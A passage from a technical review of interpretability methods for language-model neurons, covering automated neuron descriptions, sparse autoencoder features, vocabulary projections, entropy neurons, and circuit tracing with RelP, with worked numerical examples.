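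| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The baseline was the same system without the fourth agent, so these gains come from rewriting and don't show that several descriptions are better than one. The fourth agent also had up to 40 chances to find a higher-scoring description, and Transluce had already shown that choosing the best of many candidates raises scores. The team compared the system with Transluce's method on a few neurons, but only printed the descriptions side by side, without scores.

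Those examples also raise doubts about whether the system finds separate concepts. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's method gave a single description about American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. *NeuronScope* gave three: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any populated place in the world. These look like the same concept described more and more broadly.

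Another neuron received six descriptions, all about computer code, two of them about the start of a comment. One of its original explanations was about calculation, but none of the final six is. The average of 4.9 descriptions for Llama is therefore a poor estimate of how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. The most frequently active neurons may also be more polysemantic than most neurons.

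### Sorting the texts instead of the descriptions

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL's last layer as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the indefinite article.

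To test a description, Gemini writes ten new texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance level. On 60 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions for each neuron averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single description. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the five averaged 0.71, against 0.55 for a method that also uses a neuron's effects on the output.

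Much of this advantage comes from having five attempts. When the team gave each GPT-2 neuron five descriptions from other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, which leaves a real but smaller gain. PRISM's descriptions scored 0.65 on average, about the same as OpenAI's.

The best score is also the wrong measure of whether a neuron has several meanings, since one accurate description is enough to raise it. If a neuron responded to five things, all five descriptions should score well. PRISM always makes five clusters, even for a monosemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on the word "a", and its exemplars come from recipes, hotel reviews and adverts. Clustering these by meaning would separate the topics, and the five descriptions could make the neuron look polysemantic. This does not always happen. For one unit, nearly all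 of the five descriptions mentioned units of time.

### What happens at weaker activations

Both methods start from strong activations, so they can miss a meaning that appears only at weaker ones. In the two-neuron example, Korean text activates neuron 1 to 1 and citations activate it to 0.7. If Korean text is common enough, it will fill all the top exemplars, and clustering them won't reveal the citations.

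Researchers have found this pattern in vision models. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron that activates most strongly on pictures of snow and more weakly on dogs. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), descriptions of the most interpretable neurons fitted the top 0.1% of activating images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different images. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) adds that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions, so the weaker ranges are not just noise.

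In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) suggest linking each concept to its own range of a neuron's activations. A neuron's activations on all texts with a given label, such as business news, formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. For the most relevant neurons, the curves for different labels overlapped little. The team then tried to remove one concept from a model by masking a neuron only when its activation was within that concept's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron.

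That is some evidence that the model uses the ranges, but the units were entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. In early layers, the curves overlapped heavily. A range also can't separate concepts that activate a unit equally strongly.

The PRISM team also drew excerpts from weaker ranges of activation. The best of five descriptions from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, only slightly above the 0.65 for random descriptions. But a description scores well on PRISM's measure only if text produced from it activates the neuron more than random text does. A correct description of text that barely activates a neuron should therefore score low, so we can't tell from this test whether these descriptions were right.

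### Replacing the neuron with SAE features

The other response to polysemantic neurons is to describe something other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the directions in which a model stores concepts. It turns a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list.

In Bricken and colleagues' version, the encoder first computes the activation of each feature $i$ from the layer's activation vector $x$:

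$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset for the whole layer and $c_i$ sets the feature's threshold. The citation detector in the table above has the same form, with a threshold of 0.7. The decoder then adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

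Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for activity, weighted by $\lambda$. In the two-neuron example, an SAE with a feature for each concept could rebuild the vector (0.7, 0.7) exactly in two ways. It could use Korean text and HTTP requests at 0.7 each, with a total activity of 1.4, or citations alone, with a total of 1. The penalty is smaller for citations alone, which is the correct answer. Newer SAEs often replace the penalty with a rule that sets all but the few largest feature activations to zero.

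A team at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. The team reported that separate features represented DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much more interpretable, and the features' automated descriptions also scored higher.

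In PRISM's benchmark, by contrast, descriptions of SAE features scored well below descriptions of neurons. The best of five descriptions averaged only 0.57 and 0.54 on two sets of features. But the neurons and features came from different models, and the score seems badly suited to features that rarely fire. It averages activations over texts of up to 512 tokens and counts a tie as a failure, so a description fails when its feature fires on neither of the texts being compared. This probably helps explain why the average description for one set scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

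### What SAE features cost

SAE features describe only an approximation of the original layer, so even accurate descriptions of them miss some of what the layer does. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment with Pythia-160M, replacing one MLP with a transcoder raised the model's prediction error to that of an early version from about a quarter of the way through training. Inserting an SAE into the residual stream raised the error further, to that of a version from about a tenth of the way through. Neurons don't have this approximation error because they are part of the original model.

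The set of features also depends on how many the researchers train. When they train more, a broad feature may split into several narrower ones. Anthropic compares this to a knob that changes the resolution, with small sets giving a coarse view and large sets a detailed one. This can be useful, but it means researchers can't use an SAE to determine how many concepts a layer contains. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really made up of features or whether features are just a convenient way to describe them.

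Another problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that start with "s" and another for "snake". Activating both on "snake" incurs a larger sparsity penalty than using the "snake" feature alone to represent both the word and its first letter, so the general feature may stop firing on that word. Its exemplars would still all start with "s", but the description "words that start with s" would fail on "snake" for no apparent reason.

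An SAE also takes billions of tokens to train, and researchers usually need a new one for each layer. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE had eight features to describe for every neuron in the layer.

SAE features can still have bad descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that Neuronpedia described as about web development instructions. New texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was described as "third-person singular verbs" but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

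Features can also change meaning with activation strength. In a variation on their five-excerpt test, Paulo and Belrose used only excerpts that activated the feature and asked a judge to pick out the one from a different activation level. If the feature represented a simple yes-or-no concept, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. A Llama model picked out a weakly activating excerpt among four of the strongest 51% of the time.

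### Running a model on its descriptions

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose ran a language model on activations predicted from descriptions. Even after they corrected the predictions, the model did about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. The raw predictions were unusable because the simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, predicted far too much activity. It predicted only about 80% of inactive units to be inactive. Only 32 of the transcoder's 32,768 units were active at any one time, so there were roughly 6,500 false activations for every 32 real ones. The team therefore adjusted each unit's predictions to match how often and how strongly the unit really fired. For example, if a unit is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. This removed most of the false activations, but also many correct ones.

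After the adjustment, the model did about as well as it had 10% to 15% of the way through training. Replacing only some of the units didn't help much. Replacing the units with the best descriptions gave about the same results as switching those units off, and replacing randomly chosen units gave worse results.

The result depended partly on the adjustment. When the team used the real distribution of activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than zero. This requires information about the test that the descriptions don't provide, but the team expected a larger sample for the adjustment to give a similar improvement. A larger sample was impractical because 10,000 prompts already took about 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose later called the results "mostly negative".

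The descriptions may still have contained some information, even though the predictions made from them had the same effect as a zero output. Units with higher detection scores also had more accurate predictions, so these scores, which take little compute, do measure something relevant. A stronger simulator than Llama might have made better use of the same descriptions. The team did not try the experiment with neurons, but neuron descriptions scored near chance across the full range of activations, which gives little reason to expect a better result.

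The main weakness of the descriptions was that they gave too little information about when a unit stays inactive. For example, "legal language" doesn't specify which legal texts leave the unit inactive. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe how they differ.

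## Describing a neuron by its effects and its weights

Nearly all the descriptions covered so far are of the text on which a unit fires. A description can instead cover the unit's effect on the model's next-token prediction, which may be quite different from that text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires mainly on text about business competition, such as "only way Amazon wins this game". When it fires, it raises the scores of "war", "wars" and the Spanish "guerra". A description written from exemplars would mention bidding and competition, while one written from the unit's effects would mention war, so a reader needs both to see that the unit promotes "war" in phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war".

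### From output weights to tokens

Write $a$ for a neuron's activation, $w$ for its output weights and $U$ for the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that produces the logits, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The neuron adds $aw$ to the residual stream. If no later step altered this, the logits would change by

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} = a\,(Uw)$$

The list $Uw$ is the neuron's vocabulary projection. When its activation is positive, the neuron most raises the logits of the tokens with the highest entries and most lowers the logits of the tokens with the lowest entries.

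Suppose a model has only three numbers in its residual stream and four tokens in its vocabulary, and a neuron has the output weights (0.4, −0.2, 0):

| Token | Row of $U$ | Projection | Change in logit at activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| war | (2, 0, 0) | 0.8 | +1.6 |
| battle | (1, −1, 0) | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| the | (1, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| peace | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.6 | −1.2 |

At an activation of 2, "war" becomes about five times as likely relative to "the", since $e^{1.6} \approx 5$. A gated neuron can also have an activation of −2, which reverses every sign in the last column, so the neuron then promotes "peace".

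The projection takes one matrix multiplication and no text, but it is only an approximation. Later layers also use the neuron's output as input, and may amplify it, cancel it or use it for something other than predicting the next word. This matters most for neurons in early layers. The formula also leaves out the rescaling of the stream just before the unembedding.

### Testing descriptions on inputs and on effects

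Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. MaxAct is the familiar method based on top-activating text. VocabProj gives the explainer 50 tokens from each end of the neuron's vocabulary projection. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts, first normally and then with the neuron fixed at a high activation. It gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average, so it captures effects that pass through later layers.

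Each description went through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. A worthless description would pass about half the time. For the output test, the team had the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think that" while holding the neuron at strong positive or negative activations, then did the same with two other randomly chosen neurons. Gemini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

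The team sampled 80 neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,560 in all, with these results:

| Evidence for the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce's published descriptions | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds, given to the explainer together | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| The three separate descriptions, joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

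Descriptions from exemplars were barely better than guessing at identifying a neuron's effects. Even Transluce's descriptions reached only 39%. If a method works for a fraction $f$ of neurons and the judge guesses on the rest, its score is $f + (1-f)/3$. By that estimate, MaxAct captured the effects of about 5% of neurons, and VocabProj captured those of only about 19%.

For neurons, combining the kinds of evidence worked fairly well on both tests, but no combination beat the best single source on either. The paper's broader claim that combinations work best comes mainly from sparse autoencoder features. On features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, one of Google's small open models, an explainer with all three kinds of evidence scored 66.6% on inputs and 64.9% on effects, while no explainer with only one kind scored above 57% on either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that units in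 MLP layers may be harder to steer by setting their activations because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually.

The team also read pairs of MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 Gemma features where both descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of the pairs, the two descriptions were similar. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the one based on effects named a broader concept. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So even when both descriptions pass the tests, a reader who sees only one will often have an incomplete idea of the feature.

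Knowing a unit's effects can also help find text that activates it. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia had classed as dead because no text in its sample activated them, and built prompts from the tokens the features affect. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they show that a feature can fire but give little evidence of when it fires in ordinary text.

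### Splitting a neuron's weights into channels

A polysemantic neuron's vocabulary projection can be as mixed as its exemplars. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate the mixture with ROTATE, a method that uses only the weights.

ROTATE looks for directions whose projections contain a few tokens with extreme values and many with values near the average. Kurtosis measures this. For a list of logits $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

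$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

The kurtosis is about 995 if one token in a thousand has a logit of 1 and the rest have 0, but −2 if half the tokens have 1 and half have 0. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the idea on neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept. The median neuron in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

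Starting from a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE turns it into a new vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(Uv)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises $v$ for moving away from the original direction. The team calls the result a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then hides the tokens that stand out in this channel and starts again from $w$, so the next search has to find a different channel. The team ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

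These searches can find channels whose top tokens rank far down in the neuron's own projection. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the median rank of those tokens was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection hides. But tokens picked at random would also have a median rank near the middle, so showing that the channels matter to the neuron requires independent evidence. Repeated runs from different starting points found much the same channels, which suggests that the results don't depend much on where the search starts, but not that the channels matter to the neuron.

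The team tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and top-activating text, so the descriptions need data even though the decomposition does not. For the input side, the team used channels of the gate weights. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the channel descriptions led to new sentences that activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did. The range was 33% to 49% for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features matched to the same weights, and chance was 17% to 25%.

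A second test measured how much of the neuron's behaviour the channels cover. A judge received a text on which the neuron fired strongly and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The judge was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The team also removed channels from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing another channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of the drop follows from arithmetic, because the team matched texts to channels by how strongly each text's vector pointed along the channel. The near-absence of change when another channel was removed is more informative, because it indicates that the channels can be separated.

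The team fed a neuron's output weights into the model with a prompt that led the model to put them into words. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens in the resulting text by 87% to 90%. This is good evidence about what the output weights contain, but the test doesn't involve the neuron firing in ordinary use.

One Gemma neuron shows how weights can add to the explanation that a list of exemplars provides. It activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". One gate channel responds to "negative" and another to "until", so both kinds of text open the gate. The other set of input weights then determines the sign. In the team's examples, it gives +1.76 for the polarity text and −2.25 for the "until" text, which leads to activations of +2.76 and −4.53. Exemplars from both ends of the activation range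 would reveal the two kinds of text, but not how the neuron produces opposite signs for them.

ROTATE describes a whole neuron by merging 25 channels from each of the two sets of input weights. A judge compared these descriptions with Transluce's for 150 Llama neurons, each time seeing a text on which the neuron fired and choosing the better explanation. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. On the top 100 texts from the same collection, it nearly tied with the rival method when that method combined exemplars with the vocabulary projection. Because the judge saw only text that activates the neuron, the test doesn't penalise overly broad descriptions, which gives a summary of up to 50 channels an advantage.

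### Finding context neurons in the first layer

Researchers can sometimes calculate directly from a model's weights what a first-layer neuron responds to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) does this for neurons in GPT2-Small that respond to the general character of the surrounding text, such as its subject or variety of English.

The obstacle is attention. A head gives each token a raw weight, then divides by the sum of all the raw weights so that they add up to 1. What a single word contributes therefore depends on every other word in the text. But some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens and depend only weakly on which tokens these are, so the sum stays fairly stable from one text to another. Gibson measured it on one ordinary "calibration text" for six such heads and then treated it as a constant. Their combined contribution to the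 input of neuron $j$ becomes a simple sum over the tokens $x_i$ in the text:

$$\text{context}_j \approx \sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ depends only on the token's position, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed number for each token, calculated from the weights. Sorting the vocabulary by $c_j$ shows which words push the neuron up or down. For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "favour", "colour", "London" and "Sydney", and the bottom includes "favor", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so an exemplar search on that text would have missed it.

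To check the approximation, Gibson compared it with the six heads' real contribution on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95. This correlation can't be compared with a simulation score, because it concerns only one part of a neuron's input, calculated with exact numbers for every token, and involves no description. The approximation was less accurate for texts such as computer code and the Bible, where common words like "the" are unusually rare or unusually frequent.

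Turning the token lists into labels still required interpretation. Gibson labelled neuron 704 "Commonwealth vs American English", while DeepSeek-R1, given the same top tokens, labelled it "UK Culture and Governance". Gibson's label fits the spellings and the Australian cities better, and covers the American words at the other end. Gibson left out several neurons whose tokens reflected offensive stereotypes, though someone auditing the model for bias would need to see them.

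Unlike exemplars, the method shows how the model computes a neuron's activity. It works because the first layer's attention heads receive token and position vectors that no earlier layer has altered. Gibson did not extend the method to deeper layers or to models that encode position by rotating vectors, such as the Llama models.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a large effect on the output without favouring any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies one such group, called entropy neurons, in the last layer. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights, yet their vocabulary projections are almost flat.

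These neurons act through the rescaling step before the unembedding. In the four-token example above, every row of $U$ has a zero in third place, so a neuron that writes only to the third number in the stream has a projection of zero for every token. But it lengthens the stream's vector, and the model then scales the whole vector back to a standard size, which shrinks the other two numbers. Suppose the logits would have been 4 for "war", 3 for "battle", 0 for "the" and −3 for "peace". If the neuron doubles the vector's length, the rescaling halves all four logits. The probability of "war" falls from 72% to 56% and that of "the" rises from 1% to 8%, while the ranking stays the same.

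GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps about a dozen of 768 directions to nearly zero, and the model's entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average activation and measured how the prediction error changed, first with the rescaling factor free to change and then with it held constant. Holding the factor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons and in some cases removed most of the neuron's effect. The team found such neurons in seven models, up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

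*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the explanation with a different experiment. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three neurons of this kind lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without the rescaling step, ablating them had almost no effect.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a passage repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences in which 100 tokens appeared twice, and during the second half they held the neuron at its average activation from the first. The entropy of the model's predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain of the repetition. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its first-half level. "Active on repeated text" would therefore describe both the induction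 heads and this neuron, although the heads make the model more confident and the neuron makes it less so.

Descriptions based on tokens do no better here. VocabProj would give the explainer the top and bottom tokens from a list whose scores are nearly equal. TokenChange would show large changes, but the tokens that drop most are the ones the model favoured in each prompt, so an average over random prompts would probably show no common theme. Avrahamy and colleagues accept that such neurons are outside ROTATE's scope. A useful description might be "fires on repeated text and makes the next-token prediction less certain". To write this, an explainer would need the change in entropy as well as lists of tokens.

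Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. Increasing the activation of one such neuron in Pythia 410M brings the prediction closer to these frequencies. It does this by suppressing common tokens, because the model on average predicts them more often than their frequency warrants. A description based on the vocabulary projection might be "promotes rare words". That would be correct, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that the neuron lowers the model's confidence by bringing its prediction closer to the overall token frequencies.

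Entropy neurons don't fully explain a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which is known to change their confidence. Both versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, so these neurons could not account for the change. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds that research on entropy neurons concerns the spread of output probabilities, not how a model forms an internal estimate of its confidence while answering.

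### How far this goes beyond correlation

The methods in this section vary in how far they go beyond correlation. A vocabulary projection comes from the weights, so an unrepresentative collection of text cannot distort it. But it predicts the neuron's effect without observing it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call VocabProj correlative. TokenChange intervenes on the model, though at activations the neuron may never reach in ordinary use. The output test used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues has the same weakness, whereas the Stanford audit swapped in activations that the model had produced itself. The experiments on entropy neurons are the strongest causal evidence here because they test a specific mechanism by blocking it, but they required a lot of manual work on a small number of neurons.

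These methods could probably confirm that OpenAI's full-stop neuron signals a capital letter, because capitalised words should then dominate its vocabulary projection and become more likely when researchers amplify it. They would have more trouble showing that it counts sentences, because the projection may then look like noise, and amplifying the neuron will reveal little unless the prompt depends on the count. Testing for this would mean identifying the later units that use the count and changing them together with the neuron, as researchers do when they steer groups of neurons inside a traced circuit.

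## From labelled neurons to circuits

Circuit research starts with a model's behaviour rather than a single neuron. Researchers look for the units that produce the behaviour and work out how those units affect one another. A common example is subject–verb agreement. After "The secretary near the cars", a model should predict "has" rather than "have", which requires it to use the singular "secretary" and ignore the plural "cars".

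*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces how one of Google's Gemma models makes verbs agree with their subjects. An attention head carries the subject's number forward and writes it to the residual stream along a single direction, which gated neurons in later layers read. When the subject is singular, one influential neuron has a negative activation, which its output weights turn into higher logits for singular verb forms. The description "plural subjects" could be accurate for that neuron's high activations, but it would leave out where the signal comes from and how the neuron affects the choice of verb.

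### Nodes, edges and two scores

In the circuits that Arora and colleagues trace, each node is one MLP neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at both "secretary" and "cars" counts as two nodes. Each edge from one node to another has a weight that estimates how much the first node's activation influences the second's. The nodes and edges can differ from prompt to prompt.

To test a circuit, the team runs the model with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation over a dataset. It then measures the result with a number $m$. For agreement, $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit's nodes work normally, $m(\overline{C})$ when only the other nodes do, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every node fixed. Averaging over the test prompts gives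 two scores:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

Suppose the model favours the correct verb by 5 logits when intact and by 1 when every node is fixed. If it favours the verb by 4.6 with only the circuit working, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it favours the verb by 1.4 with only the circuit's nodes fixed, completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

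Researchers need both scores to evaluate a circuit because a second set of neurons may be able to do the same job. The first set alone can then reach a faithfulness of 1, but when researchers disable the first set, the second still makes the model prefer the right verb, and the completeness score stays high. Both scores are averages, so overshooting on some prompts can hide shortfalls on others.

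### Estimating a neuron's importance with RelP

The most direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to replace its activation with the one from another prompt and run the model again, as the Stanford audit did. This is called activation patching, and doing it one neuron at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt. Gradients are much faster, because a single backward pass through the network computes the rate at which $m$ changes with each neuron's activation. But a gradient is only accurate for tiny changes, and in a deep network with many nonlinear steps it can be badly wrong about larger ones.

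RelP, short for relevance patching, simplifies the model before taking the gradient. For one particular prompt, it freezes part of each nonlinear operation at its current value. The weights that decide how much each token attends to the others become constants, and so does the factor that rescales the residual stream. In a gated neuron, the fraction $\sigma(g)$ becomes a constant too. The simplified model still gives exactly the same output on that prompt, but its gradients are less erratic. The score of a neuron $v$ is

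$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ is the same prompt with the subject's number changed. If a neuron's activation is 3 on "parents" and 1 on "parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 logits. When there is no matching prompt, the method uses zero in place of $v(x')$, so the score is simply the activation times the gradient.

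Multiplying each of a gated neuron's two inputs by its gradient counts the activation about twice. For example, if the gate value is 5 and the second weighted sum is 4, the activation is about 20, but each input is credited with about 20, or about 40 in total. RelP corrects this by halving both credits so that they add up to the activation.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with real activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts like "Then, Tom and Mary went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. Arora and colleagues, who had developed the same method at about the same time, were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

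Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it does not measure any effect a neuron has on which earlier token an attention head attends to. A circuit could therefore lack neurons that matter for this reason. The faithfulness tests used the original model, so leaving them out would have lowered the circuit's score.

### Agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora's team took its test of subject-verb agreement from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which had traced agreement through SAE features. The earlier study found features in early layers that detect the subject's number and features in later layers that promote the matching verb form. The test covers four kinds of agreement: in simple sentences like "The parents are", inside a relative clause, across a relative clause, and across a phrase like "near the cars". For each kind, the team used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the nodes of Llama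 3.1 8B, kept the highest-ranked nodes, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs.

Earlier circuit studies that compared neurons with SAE features had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", instead of the activations inside the MLP. Using the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same faithfulness. The team attributes this to the activations being a privileged basis, unlike the output entries. A single neuron usually writes to most entries of the output vector, so a circuit made of entries would need many of them to preserve one neuron's effect.

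With RelP, about 200 nodes were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The standard alternative, integrated gradients, averages several gradients taken at points between the two activations. It needed more neurons to reach the same result, and ten backward passes instead of RelP's one.

Two hundred neurons are a tiny share of the model's total, but they are not the whole mechanism. The nodes in this test are all MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep working normally. Something other than the 200 neurons still has to carry the grammatical number of "secretary" to the end of the sentence.

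*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) includes this step. Its circuit for Pythia-1B, a smaller open model, has 18 neurons and one attention head, yet performs nearly as well as a candidate set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. Some of the neurons promote the correct verb, and others seem to work against it. The paper doesn't present this circuit as the complete mechanism, because another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject's number.

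Edges were much less sparse than nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora's team needed about 100,000 edges to get more than 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many connections is unreadable, so a circuit can have few nodes and still be hard to follow.

### Neurons and SAE features compared

With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but with RelP the two were about the same size. This was unexpected because researchers had largely given up on tracing circuits through neurons, which they thought were too polysemantic.

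SAEs also fail to reconstruct part of a layer's activity. In the benchmark, a circuit of SAE features, unlike a neuron circuit, can include this error as a separate node. The error node can be important to the score but has no interpretation.

The result may not extend to other behaviours. The test sentences come from templates, and the score compares only two verb forms. Grammatical number is also one of the most common distinctions in language, so a model is likely to represent it clearly. Because of superposition, a behaviour that depends on a rare concept could involve many more neurons.

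The SAEs for Llama came from one published collection, Llama Scope, and had eight times as many features as their input had dimensions. The team got similar results for two Gemma 2 models with SAEs from Google, and widening the SAEs from 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference. But the benchmark left out transcoders, which are a stronger alternative because they imitate what an MLP computes.

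Circuits of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to understand. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features were far more accurate than descriptions of neurons, so a circuit of 200 features might be easier to understand than a circuit of 200 neurons.

### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced these steps in a Claude model using transcoder features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

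They took the sum of the five highest next-token logits as $m$ and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every circuit, whatever the task. This left 257 neurons. The team then looked up the descriptions that Transluce had published for them and picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups:

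| Group | Neurons | From the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word "state" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mostly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | all mention the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | one is about words ending in "un" |

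The team steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and in the way the groups' names suggest. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. This is good evidence that these neurons help the model identify the state, while others lead it to answer with a capital.

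One of the "say a capital" neurons had a higher attribution score than the rest of its group, so the team tested it on all 50 questions in its dataset. Its description was about the word "is" in text on state capitals. For most questions, varying this one neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The Stanford audit of GPT-2 XL had found no task on which swapping one neuron's activation changed the answer as expected. The two tests differ in model and method, but how the neuron was chosen probably matters too, because the team had already used attribution to identify this one as important to the same questions.

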